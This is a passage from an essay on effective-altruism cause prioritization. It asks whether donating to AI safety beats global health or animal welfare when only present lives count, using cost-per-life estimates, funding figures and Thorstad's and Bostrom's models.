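A single date doesn't capture the whole change, because a forecast spreads probability over many years. In 2020 Cotra put a 20–30% probability on transformative AI arriving after 2100 or never, and almost nobody now alive will see the next century. Moving all of that probability into the coming decade would raise the stakes for people now alive by a further 25–40%. Even with that increase, a nearer date multiplies the lives at stake by about two and the years of life by three or four.

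All of this depends on ignoring anyone born between now and the catastrophe. The United Nations expects more than ten billion people to be alive in 50 years. A donor who cares equally about everyone alive when a catastrophe happens would consider the later one slightly worse. Near-termist staff at Open Philanthropy, who cared about future people too, may have been closer to this donor's view than to the strict person-affecting view. For them, a nearer date had even less effect on how many lives were at stake.

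The case based on the interests of people now alive was therefore already substantial when AI seemed decades away. If that case now seems far stronger, the nearer date explains only a small part of the difference.

### What else changed along with the date

People who shorten their timelines often revise other terms in the calculation too, and those revisions can matter more. The most important of these terms is the probability of catastrophe. If a grant removes a fixed fraction of the risk, a donor whose estimate of the risk rises from 2% to 20% should value the grant ten times as highly. Someone who once doubted that transformative AI would come this century may have raised their estimate about tenfold.

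*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. Those doubts would weaken the case for AI grants for both a longtermist and a donor who cares only about people alive today, since both multiply the stakes by the same probability of catastrophe.

Discounting can enlarge the effect of the date. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) builds on a well-known economic model in which people face a constant risk of death and, for that reason alone, give steadily less weight to later years. The table already reflects mortality. Its fall from 80 million lives to 36 million over 45 years is equivalent to a discount rate of a little under 2% a year, and its fall in years of life is equivalent to a rate of nearly 4%. If a donor discounts by a further 3% a year for other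 reasons, lives saved in five years count for almost four times as much as lives saved in 50. Together with mortality, this means the nearer date multiplies the lives at stake by about eight and the years of life by nearly 20. Most of that increase comes from the donor's choice of discount rate, and a donor whose rate already allows for mortality would be counting it twice.

A nearer date also leaves less time to act, which affects how much risk a grant can remove. Training a new generation of safety researchers or passing a treaty takes years. Work stops being useful at Mowshowitz's point of no return, which may come before anyone dies. But Karnofsky's early worry that work on a distant technology might be futile fades when researchers can experiment directly on advanced systems. Shorter timelines therefore make slow projects less valuable and some fast projects more valuable, so no single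 multiplier fits the whole field.

Finally, donors have already spent much more. If ten times the money does twice the good, as Karnofsky guessed, and returns diminish smoothly, the last dollar of the larger budget does about a fifth as much good as the last dollar of the smaller one. That would offset the entire increase in years of life at stake when a catastrophe is five years away instead of 50.

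Coefficient Giving expected its grants for AI safety and biosecurity to reach about $1 billion in 2026, up from more than $500 million the year before. By Karnofsky's guess, a full doubling of funding would lower the value of the last dollar by almost 40%. That may be too pessimistic for this field now, because the funder said in its hiring notice that it had more promising opportunities than its staff could evaluate and that its main shortage was staff rather than money. If so, hiring another grantmaker might do more good than donating more money.

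### Why a vast future needs the danger to pass

The date matters even less to a longtermist. If humanity could last for a billion years, it makes almost no difference whether extinction comes in five years or in 50. The amount of danger that remains after AI arrives matters far more.

The philosopher David Thorstad has explored this with a simple model of the value of reducing risk. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) extends earlier work by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and *High risk, low reward* develops the argument. Thorstad calls people pessimists if they think existential risk this century is very high, say 20%. He argues that pessimism usually weakens the claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value, even though it may seem to strengthen the case for reducing it. He does not object to counting future people or to multiplying small probabilities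 by large stakes, so longtermists cannot dismiss the argument by defending those steps.

In the model, every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. This equals the value of only four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and of nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

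Suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, the value of this century plus the expected value of all later ones. The project's value is the product of the two, which is *f* × *v* because *r* cancels out. A higher risk gives the project more to remove, but it also shortens the expected future. Halving a risk of 20% therefore does as much good as halving a risk of 2%. Eliminating this century's risk gains the value of one century.

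By Bostrom's cautious figure, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion was worth a hundred trillion lives. In Thorstad's model, the same reduction is worth about 5,000 years of life if ten billion people are alive at any time and the risk stays at 20% per century. For people alive today, with a catastrophe five years away, it is worth about 330 years of life. The future still counts for more, but only by a factor of about 15.

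Thorstad tried several ways of restoring the vast payoff. One was to assume that later centuries are more valuable, since they may hold more people living better lives. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half the value of the present century. If it grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5 times the present century's value. Growth produces enormous values only when risk is very low. With the faster growth and a risk of 0.02% per century, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth about five million times the present century's value, but a pessimist cannot use that figure because pessimists believe the risk is much higher.

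Another assumption was that work done now lowers the risk in every future century. If the risk starts at 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth, to 18%, in every century gains only five-ninths of a century's value. Cutting it by 90%, to 2%, gains 45 centuries' worth. It is hard to think of an institution founded today that would keep the risk down for thousands of years.

The assumption that most increases the value of reducing risk is that the risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present danger. Thorstad calls this the time of perils. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after it. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then gains about 20 centuries' worth of value, compared with a tenth of a century's worth if the risk never falls. If the dangerous period lasts five centuries, the gain drops to about eight centuries' worth. If it lasts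 only one century but the later risk settles at 1%, the gain is two. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper lists three conditions for reducing risk to have overwhelming value: the perilous period lasts fewer than 50 centuries, the risk afterwards is below 1% per century, and centuries keep growing in value.

Thorstad examined three arguments that the danger will pass and found none convincing. In a forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one participant described a rival model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which research on safety technologies makes the risk fall exponentially. The conclusion then depends on whether safety research works that quickly.

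Short AI timelines could support the time of perils hypothesis if the arrival of advanced AI is a single dangerous transition. Humanity might survive it and then use the new systems to guard against other threats. But AI could also add a permanent danger if every later generation of systems could cause a new disaster. We can't determine which is more likely from a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

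The present-generation case does not depend on the danger passing, because a person who would die in a catastrophe five years from now loses the rest of their life whether or not the following centuries are safe. Thorstad's model therefore weakens the longtermist argument for AI safety but leaves the figures in the table of present lives unchanged. It also narrows the gap between the two arguments. If the risk will stay high, future people outweigh present ones by perhaps an order of magnitude, and the stakes in the two arguments can be similar in size.

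### What short timelines do to global health

Short timelines also affect the causes that Open Philanthropy used to call near-termist, because many of their benefits arrive late. Deworming charities, for example, give schoolchildren cheap pills against parasitic worms, and much of the case for doing so is that treated children may earn more as adults.

Suppose deworming raises a child's income by the same amount each year, from ten years after treatment until 50 years after. If a catastrophe killed everyone in five years, none of that benefit would arrive. If it came in 15 years, an eighth would. The usual estimate would hold only if the catastrophe were at least 50 years away. On these figures, the benefits come after the date when Cotra expects AI to outperform every expert.

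Deworming could also lose value if AI goes well, because a small rise in wages means little to someone in a world of abundance. A donor might think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, a 50% chance of abundance that makes the extra income irrelevant, and a 40% chance that life continues much as before. Deworming would then keep about 40% of its estimated value. That is a serious loss for a charity that was narrowly ahead of the alternatives, though the estimate again changes only a few-fold.

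Short timelines favour keeping people alive and relieving pain now over raising their incomes in 30 years' time. A child saved from malaria would lose later years in a catastrophe, as everyone would. But if AI brought abundance, the child would be alive to enjoy it, and the bed net that prevented the death would have done more good than the usual estimate suggests. This changes priorities within global health, even for a donor who never considers giving to AI safety.

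Shorter timelines also affect when people give. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025) wrote as a biologist in their thirties who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge and felt unable to contribute to AI safety. ScienceMon would not be around to help anyone in 2040 if superintelligence went horribly, and nobody would need the help much if it went wonderfully. Both outcomes seemed to favour giving aggressively to global health while it was still possible.

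In a reply to ScienceMon, CalebMaresca objected that the outcome might be neither of these. AI could replace most human labour and leave billions without work or savings. Money would then be more valuable to the people who had it, and a donor who had saved could help when the need was greatest. Animals might still need help even if AI turned out well for humans. Tristan Cook thought money would more likely stop being useful after superintelligence, either because humans had lost control or because the world had become too strange for private wealth to matter much. He favoured spending faster.

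CalebMaresca's scenario is plausible enough to justify keeping some money in reserve. But it supports saving only if donors can still use their money and the poor still need it, and a fair chance that either condition fails is enough to support giving sooner.

Another participant in ScienceMon's discussion, Jackson Wagner, had earlier mocked the idea of a funder who, convinced that transformative AI was imminent, rushed money into quick improvements in welfare. Wagner thought such a funder should try to influence the transition instead. In the reply to ScienceMon, Wagner was gentler about individual donors and suggested looking for projects between proven health charities and technical AI safety. One example was getting new treatments developed with AI to poor countries quickly. Patients would benefit soon after the treatments appeared, and the precedent might influence how people later shared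 the gains from AI.

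## Whether AI risk is the best cause on present lives alone

People who say that the case for AI safety doesn't need longtermism sometimes mean that people alive today have strong reason to want more done about the risk, and sometimes that a donor who counts only people alive today should choose AI safety over malaria nets, farm animals and everything else. If a catastrophe is five years away, lowering its probability by one percentage point would, in expectation, save about 80 million people now alive, which supports the first claim. The second claim also depends on what that percentage point costs and what else the money could do.

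People alive today have strong reason to act if advanced AI could well kill a large part of humanity in their lifetimes, some available measures would make this less likely, and those measures cost less than people already pay to avoid other causes of death. Showing that AI safety is the best cause also requires estimating how much risk the next dollar removes after everyone else has given, converting that into a cost per life saved, and finding no other cause with a lower one. American agencies will spend millions of dollars to prevent one death, while the best charities do it for a few thousand, so a programme could easily be worth funding by the government's standard and still be a poor choice for a donor.

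### Why people alive today have reason to act

Neel Nanda, who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic to work on safety, argued in 2022 that introductions to effective altruism could leave out most of the moral philosophy. For most people, he thought, a chance of at least 1% that AI would cause human extinction in their lifetime was enough to justify spending a career on the problem, and so was a chance of at least 0.1% that a pandemic would. He did not really consider himself a longtermist and cared somewhat more about people alive now than about those born later.

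His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. He reasoned that evolution had produced the human brain under severe constraints, so engineers could probably build something at least as capable. Specifying the right objective for such a system is hard, and a system that can plan and understands its position may have reason to seek power over people. He wanted precautions like those for bridges and planes, which people expect to fail far less often than one time in a thousand.

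Nanda's two numbers show that the problem is important, but not whether anyone can do much about it. One commenter replied that a 1% risk is a reason to act only if there is a good plan for reducing it, and that many people in the field believed careless work would make things worse. Nanda accepted that someone could reasonably put climate change, global poverty or factory farming first.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). Cotra's forecast at the time gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Alexander concluded that for anyone under about 50, unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know". He thought longtermists and people who planned carefully for the next hundred years would rarely disagree in practice.

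To support this, Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 present lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for $30 million. A near-termist would therefore turn down a project that cost more than $30 million and offered only that chance. Alexander doubted that such a case would arise, because he expected $30 million to buy a much larger reduction in risk. His argument depends mostly on that expectation, and he gave no evidence for it.

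The journalist Matthew Yglesias argued in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (Slow Boring) that the dispute about AI is factual, not philosophical. He imagined a researcher who, while studying bed nets, discovers a new malaria parasite that will probably wipe out humanity within a generation. The researcher would need to convince people that the parasite was real, but they wouldn't need to accept the moral outlook that had led the researcher to study malaria.

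The parasite example works because money for treatment and control would clearly help. For AI, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley try to supply the missing costs and benefits in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They use the test that American agencies apply to rules on road safety and pollution. Agencies estimate how much people would pay for a small reduction in their chance of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, the group would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's main value for a life in 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

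Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% for the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

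Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme of pandemic defence, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research costing less than $400 billion. They judge that it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life and a steep discount rate of 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans alive today. They think a cut of half a percentage point is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. With the department's main value for a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs.

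The weakest input is the programme's effect. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a great many worlds like ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This is a judgement, but a modest one, and the programme would also pay for itself partly by preventing smaller pandemics. This is good evidence that governments should spend more, whatever they think of future generations.

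The same figures make the programme look much less attractive to a donor. Cutting the risk of five billion deaths by half a percentage point saves an expected 25 million lives worldwide, at $16,000 each. GiveWell's charities save a life for about a quarter to a third of that. But most of the programme's money would go to biological defence, and Shulman and Thornley put spending on AI safety and governance at no more than $10 billion. That spending would match GiveWell's charities on cost per life saved if it produced about a tenth of the risk reduction, but they do not estimate its share.

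### Lifland's comparison with other causes

Eli Lifland, later a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, was suspicious of how neatly the two moral views agreed that people should work on existential risk, whether or not they cared about future generations. In August 2022 he estimated the cost per life saved, or the equivalent, of several kinds of work, counting only current lives.

| Work | Cost per life or equivalent | Main assumption |
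|---|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $125–1,250 | $100 million to $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points |
| AI risk | $375 | $3 billion removes a hundredth of a 10% risk |
| Animal welfare | $450 | It does about ten times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities |
| Biological risk | $1,000 | The work is about a hundred times as cost-effective as a published, conservative estimate |
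| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion removes a hundredth of a 40% risk of a war that kills five billion |
| Global health | $4,500 | GiveWell's estimate |

The figure for AI began with an old guess by 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. Lifland assumed that the spending would last for 30 years and that "1%" meant a hundredth of the existing risk. With a 10% risk and eight billion people, $3 billion would then save eight million lives, at $375 each. If 80,000 Hours meant a full percentage point, the cost would be $37.50 a life.

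AI safety comes out 12 times as cost-effective as global health in this table. Lifland thought such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, so he concluded that the causes were roughly equal. He also concluded that anyone who ranked existential risk far above the others probably needed to care about future people too.

Lifland also answered Alexander's example. Paying $30 million for a one-in-a-million chance works out to $3 billion for cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points. That is three times the top of the price range in the table's first row, well within the margin of error. He thought a near-termist might therefore have to turn down some projects that longtermists would fund.

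But the range in that row came from a proposed funding bar, not from the results of any project. Linch, a forum member, asked how much effective altruists should be willing to pay to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, and suggested a fund that would pay $100 million to $1 billion. A commenter objected that willingness to pay a price does not show that any project can achieve the reduction at that price. For example, GiveWell could offer to fund anything that saved a life for $500 and might still find nothing to fund.

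Linch replied that the bar reflected how much money longtermist donors had, and that many of the numbers behind it came from an afternoon of fairly clear thinking and a few days of looser thought. Some of the projects Linch favoured would also help survivors rebuild after a catastrophe, which would do little for the people it killed. The range could still be right, but it isn't evidence about costs, so the comparison is better without it.

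Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy thought the available projects reduced AI risk much less per dollar than Lifland had assumed. He suggested that donors might have to value future people for AI work to beat bed nets, though perhaps not for it to meet the government's standard. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was less impressed by Lifland's argument. If work on existential risk was "merely 4-20X better" without counting future people, he did not consider that decisive against the present-generation case.

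Yglesias answered Lifland by calling the idea of prioritizing here "a little bit fake". He argued that a typical person quickly runs out of useful things to do about AI. He wrote five columns a week and could help by taking the risk seriously in print, but repeating himself would have helped nobody. He could also give 10% of his newsletter's subscription revenue to GiveWell's recommendations without taking anything away from AI safety. He had never heard anyone claim to need only another $75 million to carry out a plan with a high probability of averting extinction, and he expected that anyone with such a plan could get the money.

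Lifland accepted this for a columnist but not for someone choosing a career, who can't take two full-time jobs. A large donor faces a similar choice, because a dollar spent on bed nets can't also pay a safety researcher. Yglesias's reply explains why many people can support both causes, but not which one the donor should choose.

### Todd's break-even

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that a donor could spend up to $234 billion to reduce existential risk by one percentage point before GiveWell's charities became the cheaper way to save present lives. With 7.8 billion people alive, that reduction would save 78 million lives in expectation, so his estimate implies that GiveWell's charities save a life for $3,000.

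Todd also calculated the most that the American government could pay to reduce the risk by one percentage point. That reduction would save 3.3 million American lives in expectation, and at $5 million per life the government could pay up to $16.5 trillion, about 70 times the donor's limit. A programme that achieved it for $1 trillion would therefore be an excellent purchase for the United States but a bad one for a donor who could fund bed nets instead.

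When Todd wrote, the world was spending less than $300 million a year on what he considered the top priorities for reducing existential risk. He guessed that the first percentage point of reduction in risk might cost $10 billion, which would make it more than 20 times as cost-effective as GiveWell. But the next point might cost $100 billion or more, because donors would already have funded the best people and projects. It would then be about twice as cost-effective as GiveWell.

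A new donor adds to what others already give, so the cost of the next reduction in risk matters more than the cost of the first. Todd expected donors and governments to spend at least tens of billions of dollars over the following decades. He thought each dollar at that stage would do between a tenth and a hundredth as much good as in the first billion, and that someone who counted only present lives could easily prefer the Against Malaria Foundation. He considered existential risk a contender for the top cause on present lives alone, and clearly the top cause for anyone with even moderate concern for future generations.

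Todd's best guess was that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk. If so, a tenfold increase in spending makes each further dollar a tenth as useful, compared with about a fifth under Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money does twice the good.

In his reply to Alexander, William MacAskill doubted that near-termists and longtermists agreed on what was best to do. Even if they did, he thought the agreement was fragile and could end as funding for existential risk grew, which it has since done.

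### The comparison in 2026

Saving a life through GiveWell now costs more than the $3,000 behind Todd's figure. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the average cost per life saved, for grants made in 2022–2024, at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash payments that encourage parents to vaccinate infants, and $5,500 for bed nets. If cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 80 million lives, a donor could pay between $280 billion and $440 billion for it before GiveWell's charities became the cheaper way to save lives. If the catastrophe is 50 years away, the limit falls to between $126 billion and $198 billion.

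These limits count every life equally. GiveWell's malaria and vitamin programmes mostly save children under five, who might have 60 years ahead of them, while the average survivor in five years' time would have about 42. A donor who counts years of life instead would lower the limits by about a third.

The next table uses $4,500 as GiveWell's cost and assumes a catastrophe five years away that would kill everyone.

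| Price of the next percentage point | Source of the price | Cost per present life | Compared with GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Todd's guess for the first point | $125 | 36 times cheaper |
| $30 billion | Lifland's assumptions about AI | $375 | 12 times cheaper |
| $100 billion | Todd's guess for the second point | $1,250 | Between three and four times cheaper |
| $360 billion | Break-even | $4,500 | Equal |
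| $1 trillion | Illustration | $12,500 | Nearly three times dearer |

Spending on AI safety has grown several-fold since 2022. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the charitable funding platform Manifund, lists the main philanthropic funders and what they expect to give. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total is somewhat too high because it includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving that also covers other catastrophic risks, and because some money is counted twice when one funder passes it to another. The total excludes AI companies' own spending on safety.

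The 2026 total is about six times Todd's $300 million. If the cost of reducing the risk by a percentage point has risen in proportion, Todd's $10 billion would now be $60 billion, and AI safety would save a present life for $750, a sixth of GiveWell's cost. Lifland's $30 billion would be $180 billion, or $2,250 per life, half of GiveWell's cost. Todd's guess for the second percentage point would be $600 billion, or $7,500 per life, which is more than GiveWell's cost.

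An extra dollar to GiveWell probably does less good than it used to, too. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025 and projects that the 2026 total will approach or exceed $1 billion. The commitment comes from Coefficient Giving. GiveWell has also lowered its cost-effectiveness threshold for funding this year from eight times its benchmark to six, so saving a life through a grant that only just qualifies now costs a third more. This strengthens the case for AI safety by comparison, but the growth of AI safety's own budget weakens that case much more.

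A donor can also start from the field's annual budget of $1.85 billion, which would save about 410,000 people through GiveWell at $4,500 a life. For its average dollar to save as many present lives, a year of AI safety philanthropy has to lower the probability of extinction by about one in 20,000. If returns diminish as Karnofsky guessed, the last dollar does about 30% as much good as the average one, so the year's giving would have to lower the probability by about one in 6,000 for the next dollar to match GiveWell's.

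Whether that is plausible depends on how large the risk is. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a few years needs to believe that a year's giving removes about one six-hundredth of the risk. Someone who puts the chance at 1% needs to believe it removes about one-sixtieth, which is much harder to justify because many of the grants will fail and AI companies may ignore much of the research that succeeds.

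Small changes in such beliefs can reverse the ranking. Suppose a donor thinks there is an 80% chance of human-level AI in the lifetimes of people now alive, a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe if it comes, and a 10% chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone. If $500 million removes 1% of that risk, it saves about 320,000 present lives at roughly $1,600 each, which is less than GiveWell's charities spend to save a life. If it removes 0.2%, each life costs about $7,800, which is more than they spend. Nobody knows enough about the effects of safety grants to tell these two cases apart.

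The donor should also allow for grants that do harm, for example by speeding up dangerous research or provoking a political backlash. If a grant has a 55% chance of lowering the risk and a 45% chance of raising it by half as much, its expected benefit is about a third of what it would be if success were certain. This would cancel a threefold advantage over bed nets, which carry little risk of this kind.

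Finally, the shortage of grantmakers may keep the field from using more money quickly. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. It argued that without that grantmaker, the money would usually go unspent. A donor who only added to the unspent money would accomplish little for now, however valuable the existing grants were.

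Funders are trying to remove this limit. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* put its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million for 2024, and Manifund put them at $351 million for 2025. Coefficient Giving also began looking for founders to start new safety organizations, and its funding for a single project could exceed $200 million. Some smaller funds accept outside donations and have their own evaluators, so donors can give through them without waiting for the largest funder to evaluate projects. But Coefficient Giving has probably already funded many of the best existing organizations, since it now has to recruit people to start new ones.

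### Which numbers are guesses

Some of the inputs are fairly reliable. Demographers know how many people are alive and roughly how long they will live. GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life requires modelling and moral judgement, but it draws on randomized trials and on surveys of whether people receive and use what the charities provide. The probability and date of an AI catastrophe are forecasts about which informed people disagree by a factor of ten or more, and the amount of risk that a dollar removes is a guess.

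Trazzi's *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025) asked whether anyone had published estimates of how much giving $10 million to a particular safety organization would reduce extinction risk. Michael Dickens, a forum member, replied that nobody could do this with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He said people could build very rough models, but they would have to make up the inputs, readers would disagree about them, and different inputs would give radically different results. He still thought more people should try. The main example anyone offered was a set of 2021 models by Nuño Sempere.

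Claire Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell before Open Philanthropy, noted how quickly the field changes. A study that GiveWell relies on may take eight years from start to publication. In AI safety, a line of research can become popular and fall out of favor within a few years, and an organization that works with one political party can lose most of its value after an election. Nanda thought a single ranking was hopeless, but that estimating the effect of an extra million dollars under stated assumptions might be useful.

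Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, used private cost-effectiveness estimates when recommending AI grants, according to a member of its staff. Austin, who works at Manifund, said in Trazzi's thread that the big funders had little incentive to publish their estimates, because they would get money either way and publication would expose them to criticism. Manifund hoped to publish some rudimentary results. When a reader asked about them in April 2026, Austin had only one analysis to offer, a comparison of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety. Donors who want a cost per present life for the whole field still have to update the 2022 figures themselves.

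Guesswork also introduces a bias, because a donor who picks the highest of many uncertain estimates of benefit will tend to pick one that is too high. The usual remedy is to lower estimates more when the evidence for them is weaker. If a donor divided the estimated benefit of AI safety by ten, Lifland's cost per life would rise from $375 to $3,750, and the twelvefold lead over global health would almost disappear.

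For someone who expects advanced AI soon and thinks catastrophe fairly likely, AI safety probably still saves present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities. But the difference is small enough that a reasonable change to one guess could reverse it. A donor who puts the risk at 1%, or who dislikes relying on guesses, has good reason to choose GiveWell's charities.

### Animals and ordinary choices

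Animal welfare is a closer competitor to AI risk than global health is. In Lifland's table, saving the equivalent of a human life costs $450 through animal welfare work and $375 through AI work. One reader objected that the animal welfare estimate valued chickens by neuron count, about the most pessimistic method available. Chickens respond to suffering much as people do, and the reader thought that work against factory farming might be 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as work on existential risk for anyone who ignored future people.

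Spending on animal welfare can do more good than spending on AI safety even if a year of an animal's life is worth far less than a year of a person's. Karnofsky calculated in 2016 that a cent spent on cage-free campaigns bought the equivalent of one good year for a hen. At $375 for a life with 42 years left, AI safety buys a year of human life for about $9. The campaigns are the better choice if a hen's year is worth more than about one nine-hundredth of a person's. If campaigns today do only a tenth as much per dollar, the threshold rises to about one-ninetieth. Many people who take animal suffering seriously would accept either figure.

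This comparison arises only for donors who count animals, including those not yet born. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, and when a company changes its policy, farmers put the next flock in a different system rather than moving the current hens out of cages. Almost every animal that benefits from a reform is therefore a future animal, so the reform has almost no value if only those alive now count. Bed nets keep most of their value on that view, because they protect children over the next few years and most of those children have already been born.

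Few donors hold such a strict view. Someone who cares about hens alive in 2030 will probably also care about children alive then. For these donors, animal welfare is still a competing cause, and AI safety is the better one only if they give animals a low weight or think safety grants are very effective.

Counting animals could change the value of preventing extinction, because the end of humanity would also be the end of factory farming. One of Lifland's readers concluded that, without longtermism, nobody could justify work on existential risk until factory farming had been phased out. Alexander raised the same problem in his own reply to Lifland, but he thought there were perhaps a dozen such awkward questions, each able to overturn the calculation, and he did not see why longtermism should be more fundamental than the rest. He was moved instead by a simpler intuition that human extinction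 would be especially bad, even compared with many billions of deaths.

The intuition that extinction is worse than the deaths it involves goes beyond counting present lives, as Lifland pointed out. Someone who holds it is giving some weight to what would have come afterwards. Alexander may be right that most people share this intuition, but a donor who relies on it isn't using the present-generation case alone.

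Alexander also thought that ordinary people do not choose causes this way. If they had to choose between preventing the deaths of everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages, they would not start by calculating healthy years of life. This is probably true, and it helps explain why people can worry about AI without any theory of future generations. But this reasoning replaces impartial concern for everyone alive with special concern for oneself and one's family. That is a poor reason to donate, because even on Lifland's optimistic cost estimate, a gift of $10,000 lowers each person's risk of death by only about one in 300 million. Lifland remarked that people who cared only about themselves and those close to them would probably do better to enjoy their lives.

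Fear for oneself and one's family is a much better reason to vote for public spending on AI safety than to donate to AI safety work, because all taxpayers share the cost of public spending. The programme that Shulman and Thornley propose would cost about $1,200 per American over ten years and lower each person's risk of death by at least one in 1,800.

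## What present people's interests imply about the speed of AI

Advanced AI might cure most diseases and slow or reverse ageing, benefits that the comparison with bed nets left out. People alive today will miss these benefits if they die before AI can provide them. Later generations would lose little from a delay, because most of them would be born after the technology arrived. A donor who stops counting future people may therefore want AI to arrive sooner, even while fearing it as much as a longtermist does.

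In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed. In a new working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people now alive and tries to work out when launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would serve them best.

### The comparison with surgery

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a bypass operation. Without the operation, the patient can expect some more months of life, with a small but rising chance of dying each day. The operation carries a much larger chance of immediate death but offers many healthy years if it succeeds. Bostrom thinks humanity's condition is also fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else alive today will die within decades. He therefore rejects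 the comparison to Russian roulette that several writers have made, because a roulette player who refuses to play is safe.

His simplest model offers only two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Where *x* is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

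(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Life expectancy is the same with or without the launch when *x*, the risk of everyone dying, is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97.1%. At any lower risk, people now alive can expect to live longer with the launch. Even a 50% risk would leave them with an average of 700 years.

The break-even risk is so high because success is assumed to add so many years of life. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%. The result also assumes that everyone gets the treatment, and one commenter on LessWrong expected only billionaires to get it. If one person in a hundred lived for 1,400 years and the rest gained nothing, the average after a successful launch would be about 54 years and the break-even risk would fall to 25%.

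### How long to wait

A patient may also postpone surgery until a better surgeon is available. Bostrom's next model therefore lets safety research reduce the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying of other causes. If the launch happens after *t* years, the average person can expect to live for

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at the continuous rate *r*. The first term is the years people live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. The best launch date is

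*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If this value is negative, people do best to launch immediately. Otherwise, they should roughly keep waiting as long as another year reduces the risk from AI by more than their risk of dying from ordinary causes during that year.

If the risk of dying from an AI launch starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting cuts it by two percentage points. In the model, about 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch. This loss almost equals the gain from waiting, so the best delay is only eight months.

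In the model, long delays make sense only when safety research reduces the risk at a moderate rate, or when the initial risk is very high. With an initial risk of 50%, it is best to launch at once if research removes 1% of the risk each year, because waiting achieves so little. The best delay is 9.4 years if research removes 10% a year, but less than two years if it removes 90%, because most of the risk is soon gone.

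Bostrom then adds three considerations in turn. The table shows how they change the best delay when research removes a tenth of the risk each year.

| What the model includes | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| A discount rate of 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after the launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
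| The same, with each extra year of life worth less than the one before | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

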